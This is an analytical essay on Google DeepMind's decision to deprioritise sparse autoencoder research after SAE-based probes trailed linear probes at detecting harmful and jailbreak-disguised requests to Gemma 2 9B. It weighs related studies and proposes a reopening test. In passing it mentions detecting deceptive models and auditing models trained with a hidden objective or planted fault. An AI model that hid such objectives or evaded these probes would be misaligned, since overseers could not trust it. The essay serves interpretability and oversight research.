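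The team wanted to know whether SAEs helped with a task that people cared about for other reasons. It chose detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The training data contained four jailbreaks. The main test used requests from other collections and two jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. Both sets also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the main test.

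Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. They thought a probe restricted to a few latents would have to rely on the concept itself, while a probe with access to every activation could also learn accidental patterns in the training data.

They found the opposite. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A probe on the best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted that data and did well on familiar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

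The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" because of this project and similar work elsewhere. It would keep using SAEs as a tool, and it denied that they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. But it predicted that SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and plausibly never would, and it speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

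### Four claims in one post

These statements have very different scopes, so an overseer has to separate them before checking anything:

- **The task claim:** on this test, probes built on the team's SAEs detected harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts less well than a linear probe.
- **The baseline claim:** current SAEs seldom beat simple methods on useful tasks.
- **The forecast:** SAEs and their relatives will probably not transform interpretability soon, and may never do so.
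- **The investment claim:** the field has put too much effort into SAEs.

The task claim is the narrowest, covering a single recipe. The baseline claim covers a family of methods as currently developed, and the forecast extends to SAEs that nobody has built yet. Only the task claim comes with a model, a data set and a score.

Even the task claim has no exact threshold for success. The team had hoped SAEs would beat the baseline, or at least come close while working differently, but it did not define "close". In some cases, the best single latent from the retrained SAEs did come close to the linear probe. An overseer would have asked for a numerical threshold before the experiment.

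Smith and colleagues based their forecast on the task result and on a further premise, that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. This is a sensible way to choose a test, but a method that is useless at one stage can become useful later.

### Checking the experiment

The linear probe's near-perfect score is a positive control for part of the set-up. It shows that the labels were learnable and that the model's activations contained the information, but not that the team's procedure would have found a suitable latent if the SAE had one.

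A flaw in an early version of the project's data provides some evidence on that. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then found that only the harmless requests contained questions. The procedure could therefore find a single latent that separated the two classes, at least when the difference was as simple as punctuation.

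The discovery also complicates the comparison. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so SAEs helped clean the data on which the linear probe then outperformed them. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team acknowledged this but thought it could have found the differences by other means.

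Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the result, because the team worked harder on the SAEs than on the competing method. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the team tried both retraining them from scratch and training them further on such responses. It also reset some of the latents, mixed the probe's prompts into the training data, and compared two ways of choosing latents. All of these attempts used one type of SAE, JumpReLU. The team described a newer type, Matryoshka, as promising but did not report trying it on this task.

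To see where the SAEs lost information, the team trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations *x̂*. On unfamiliar prompts, these scored lower than probes on the original activations, by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. If these figures are differences in AUROC, the probe on activations rebuilt by the original SAEs scored about 0.95. It therefore ranked roughly one pair of harmful and harmless prompts in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.95 would be about 0.004, so chance in the choice of prompts could not explain a gap of 0.048. But the test contained only two unseen jailbreaks, too few to show how much the gap varies between jailbreaks.

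The experiment had much less power to compare the ways of retraining SAEs. The team found no significant differences among them and suspected that its set-up was too noisy. The team gave no margin for an equivalence test, so the result does not show that the choice of training method is unimportant.

A bigger weakness is that the linear probe left almost no room for improvement. It scored 0.999, so the best possible SAE could have gained only 0.001. The test could show that SAEs were worse or about as good, but not that they were better. A task on which linear probes scored 0.90 would have left room for SAEs to do better.

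Smith and colleagues later doubted whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. They suggested several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a few latents from even a perfect SAE would detect it poorly. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form, or missed some, and better training might fix either problem. Or they may have represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for future SAEs.

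Failing a test is weak evidence against a method if a good method might fail it too. Suppose an overseer thought there was a 30 percent chance that SAEs would prove broadly useful, and that a useful method would fail a test like this 60 percent of the time and a useless one 95 percent of the time. One failure would lower the overseer's estimate from 30 percent to 21 percent, and four independent failures would lower it to 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but the small drop after one failure fits the team's judgement that its results were "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". The case for stopping therefore depended on how many other failures there were and how independent they were.

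### A wider test by a partly overlapping team

The team cited three parallel projects with negative results. Farrell and others tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Wu and others studied detecting concepts and steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. The third project, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to DeepMind's experiment. It compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 data sets, with tasks that included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence followed from another.

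Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes would help somebody who already had five standard methods. For each data set, they picked the best method on validation data and measured it on test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test score fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class up to 19 times as common as the other, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

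They also tested eight data sets in which the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and ordinary probes generally did better there too. In one case, this was because a latent that responded to the phrase "living room" did not respond to the French equivalent, so its AUROC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 after they were translated into French. This supports the explanation that SAEs learn some concepts in a distorted form.

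The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look successful when it isn't. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined information from every token in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes do the same on 60 of their data sets, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then built an ordinary probe that could also use every token, and the share fell to 8.7 percent.

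SAEs had some success with faulty labels. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, classifications based on one latent often differed from the labels, and were often correct when they did. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using only that latent did considerably better than the ordinary probe. But the ordinary probe could also be used to find many of the errors, so an SAE was not essential.

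This is good evidence for the baseline claim when the task is to detect a concept that somebody has already named. Kantamneni and colleagues did not extend the claim to other uses of SAEs, and described their work as one data point rather than a verdict on SAEs. They also noted that even a perfect set of concepts might give a probe only a small advantage.

These projects are not fully independent of one another. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both this study and the DeepMind post. Both projects used the same layer of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from the same DeepMind collection, Gemma Scope. Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the post, worked on the study by Farrell and others. If the Gemma Scope SAEs had an unusual flaw, it could have affected more than one result. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another group. The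 study by Wu and others shares no authors with the post, and Apollo Research, a separate organisation, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. For the baseline claim, then, the failures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be, but clearly stronger than a single failure.

### Do SAEs find the true features?

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, none of them from DeepMind, published a result that seemed much more damaging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they made artificial activations by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixing an average of about 20 into each example. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on these activations and counted how many of the original directions the latents matched.

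The original abstract reported that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features, although they explained 71 percent of the variation in the data. It concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The 9 percent figure was wrong as a statement about SAEs in general, and the revised paper makes a narrower claim. Three of the four types of SAE recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, but the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. In a simpler version of the test, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another type, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

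Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, where nobody knows the true features. They compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which they had fixed part of the network at random values, or kept it close to them. If training discovers real features, the random versions should do much worse. These are the results for BatchTopK on a smaller Gemma model:

| Version | Variation explained | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Score for editing facts |
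|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Latents' directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Latents' directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract states that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the table shows that those two scores come from different baselines. The baseline that scored 0.73 on editing was 0.06 behind trained SAEs on probing, and the one that scored 0.69 on probing was 0.17 behind on editing. Across all the models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two measures, with three seeds each. The other 19 differences were not significant, but that does not show that the baselines are equivalent to trained SAEs. Still, the results show that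 a high score on one of these measures is poor evidence that an SAE has found real features, since a partly random one can score nearly as well.

None of this tests DeepMind's task or baseline claims, which concern usefulness. An SAE could miss most of the true features and still help someone find a fault in a model, and Smith and colleagues had argued that an imperfect decomposition might be good enough. The study is more relevant to the forecast, because it shows that standard scores can be a poor guide for building better SAEs. TopK's success with artificial data suggests that design matters, but on real activations its random versions also stayed competitive. Korznikov and colleagues now present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

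### Replies on behalf of sparse autoencoders

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but dispute how widely they apply. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper presented at ICML in 2026, they point out that in all the failed tasks somebody named the concept in advance. Researchers tried to detect harmful intent, steer a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge or remove knowledge of bioweapons. If you can name a concept, you can collect examples and train a probe, or put the concept in a prompt. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it produces a list of candidates.

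Their examples include finding which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it, and tracing which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers or plans a line of verse. A linear probe can't do either job alone, because someone must first choose the concept it will detect. This is a sound reason to narrow the baseline claim, though Movva is also the lead author of the headline study and so has an interest in the method. DeepMind's team had already largely conceded the point. Its post listed generating hypotheses about text and auditing models as promising uses of SAEs, and the team was enthusiastic about using them to explore mysterious failures.

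It is still uncertain whether SAEs discover unknown concepts better than other methods do. One other method is to show a language model a few hundred headlines and ask it what the popular ones have in common. In a competition at Anthropic, teams looked for a secret objective that researchers had trained into a model, and teams with SAEs won. To attribute their success to the SAEs, an overseer would need to compare these teams with equally skilled ones that had everything except SAEs.

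Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a different case in the discussion under DeepMind's post. Marks attributed only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems, and expected more to come from cases where the concept is known but nobody can collect data that isolates it. For instance, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. Marks and colleagues had used SAEs to remove that reliance without any examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting certain words works well on this task, which weakens the example but not the general argument. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

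Others have tried to improve SAEs on the tasks where they failed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found that those with more interpretable latents were only slightly better for steering. Selecting latents by how much they changed the model's next-word predictions raised steering scores by 52.52 percent over the best earlier selection rule. Some of the earlier failures at steering may have come from choosing the wrong latents. But to refute the baseline claim, the new rule would have to beat prompting and fine-tuning, which outperformed SAEs in the study by Wu and others, and not just other ways of using SAEs.

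It is also hard to tell whether SAEs are improving. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which introduces a large artificial test for SAEs, argues that benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to distinguish better designs from worse ones. If so, the lack of a significant trend is only weak evidence that progress has stalled.

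### DeepMind's later release

In December 2025, nine months after the decision, the same team released thousands of new SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and related tools for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. All six authors had also signed the March post. They said they released the new SAEs because of a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex tasks.

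The team had never promised to stop using SAEs, so this release is not the reversal it appears to be. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on SAEs remains a low priority and presents the release as a service to other researchers. The release did draw on the earlier work. The team trained the SAEs for chat models on the models' own responses, as it had recommended in March, and adopted a version of the Matryoshka method. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says this method helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves flaws.

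The release is evidence that SAEs have users and that the team considered them worth a large engineering effort, but not that they beat simple methods. McDougall and colleagues note that training a full set of SAEs still takes a lot of resources compared with probes. The release does make one check much easier, because anyone can now repeat the harmful-intent experiment on newer SAEs without training them.

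### What drove the decision

Besides its experiment, the team cited the parallel failures, the shortage of convincing successes after so much work, and known flaws in what SAEs learn. It also named subjects it wanted to study instead, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. The argument is that other work would be more valuable, which can be true even if SAEs are useful. Suppose continuing had a 10 percent chance of producing something worth 100 units, and another project of the same size had a 30 percent chance of producing something worth 50. The expected values would be 10 and 15, so the team should switch.

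Some public evidence supports this account. The team had invested heavily in SAEs, published new designs for them and expected them to do well on this test. Its reputation gave it a reason to continue, so its stated reasons for stopping are less likely to be a convenient excuse than those of a team with nothing at stake. The team also reported details that weakened its own case, such as that SAEs had helped clean the data.

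Other evidence suggests a wider cause. In December, Nanda (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had spent the past year moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now preferred problems that were directly relevant to making advanced AI go well and that it was best placed to work on. The SAE decision falls within that year. The disappointing results may have caused the change of strategy, or a change already under way may have led the team to judge SAEs by their practical usefulness and drop them. The March post fits both accounts, since the team described the experiment as a test of whether SAEs deserved priority.

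An outsider can carry out only parts of the four tests of a stated reason. The post does not date the internal decision, so outsiders cannot check whether it came before the last results. If failure to beat simple baselines had been the whole reason, it should also have ruled out any replacement projects that had not yet beaten one, but the post does not compare those projects with baselines. The later surge of useful work with SAEs partly rebutted the stated reason. The team responded by building tools but did not resume fundamental research, which suggests that a lack of applications was not the only reason. Internal plans, staffing records and computing budgets could resolve more of this, but they are not public. The real reason therefore remains uncertain, although nothing public contradicts the team's account.

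### Verdicts and a reopening condition

Using the four verdicts for claims, an overseer could record the following.

| Claim | Verdict | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| On this test, SAE probes detected harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts less well than a linear probe | Supported | A large gap despite extensive tuning, for one model, one type of SAE and two unseen jailbreaks |
| Current SAEs seldom beat simple methods on useful tasks | Supported at a narrower scope | Consistent failures where somebody names the concept in advance, but few fair comparisons where nobody can |
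| SAEs and their relatives will probably not transform interpretability soon, and may never do so | Not established | The tests covered existing SAEs, and the team could not tell fixable flaws from fundamental ones |
| The field has invested too much in SAEs | Not established | The team offered this as speculation and gave no figures for the effort spent or the value of the alternatives |

The decision was reasonable even though only the first claim is fully supported. The team only needed to believe that its next year would be better spent on something else, and the narrower version of the baseline claim was evidence for that. The team also limited the decision to fundamental research, and only for now. Another laboratory should not treat the decision as a finding that SAEs cannot work, particularly if it wants to search for unknown concepts.

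The team did say when it might return: if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the method's core problems. Neither condition has a threshold, a date or a person responsible for checking. A more useful version would target the use that the negative results leave open:

> The team should reopen fundamental SAE research if auditors with SAEs find the planted fault in at least 70 of 100 test models, and equally skilled auditors with the same budget and every other tool find it in no more than 50. The auditors must not know what kind of fault to expect. The test should also include a third group of auditors whose SAEs have random directions. A named team member looks for such results every six months.

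With 100 models per group, the comparison has slightly more than 80 percent power to detect a true rise from 50 to 70 percent. The third group, which uses random directions, is included because of Korznikov and colleagues' results. If auditors do just as well with random directions, the benefit comes from having a long list of candidates, and funding better SAE training would be a mistake.
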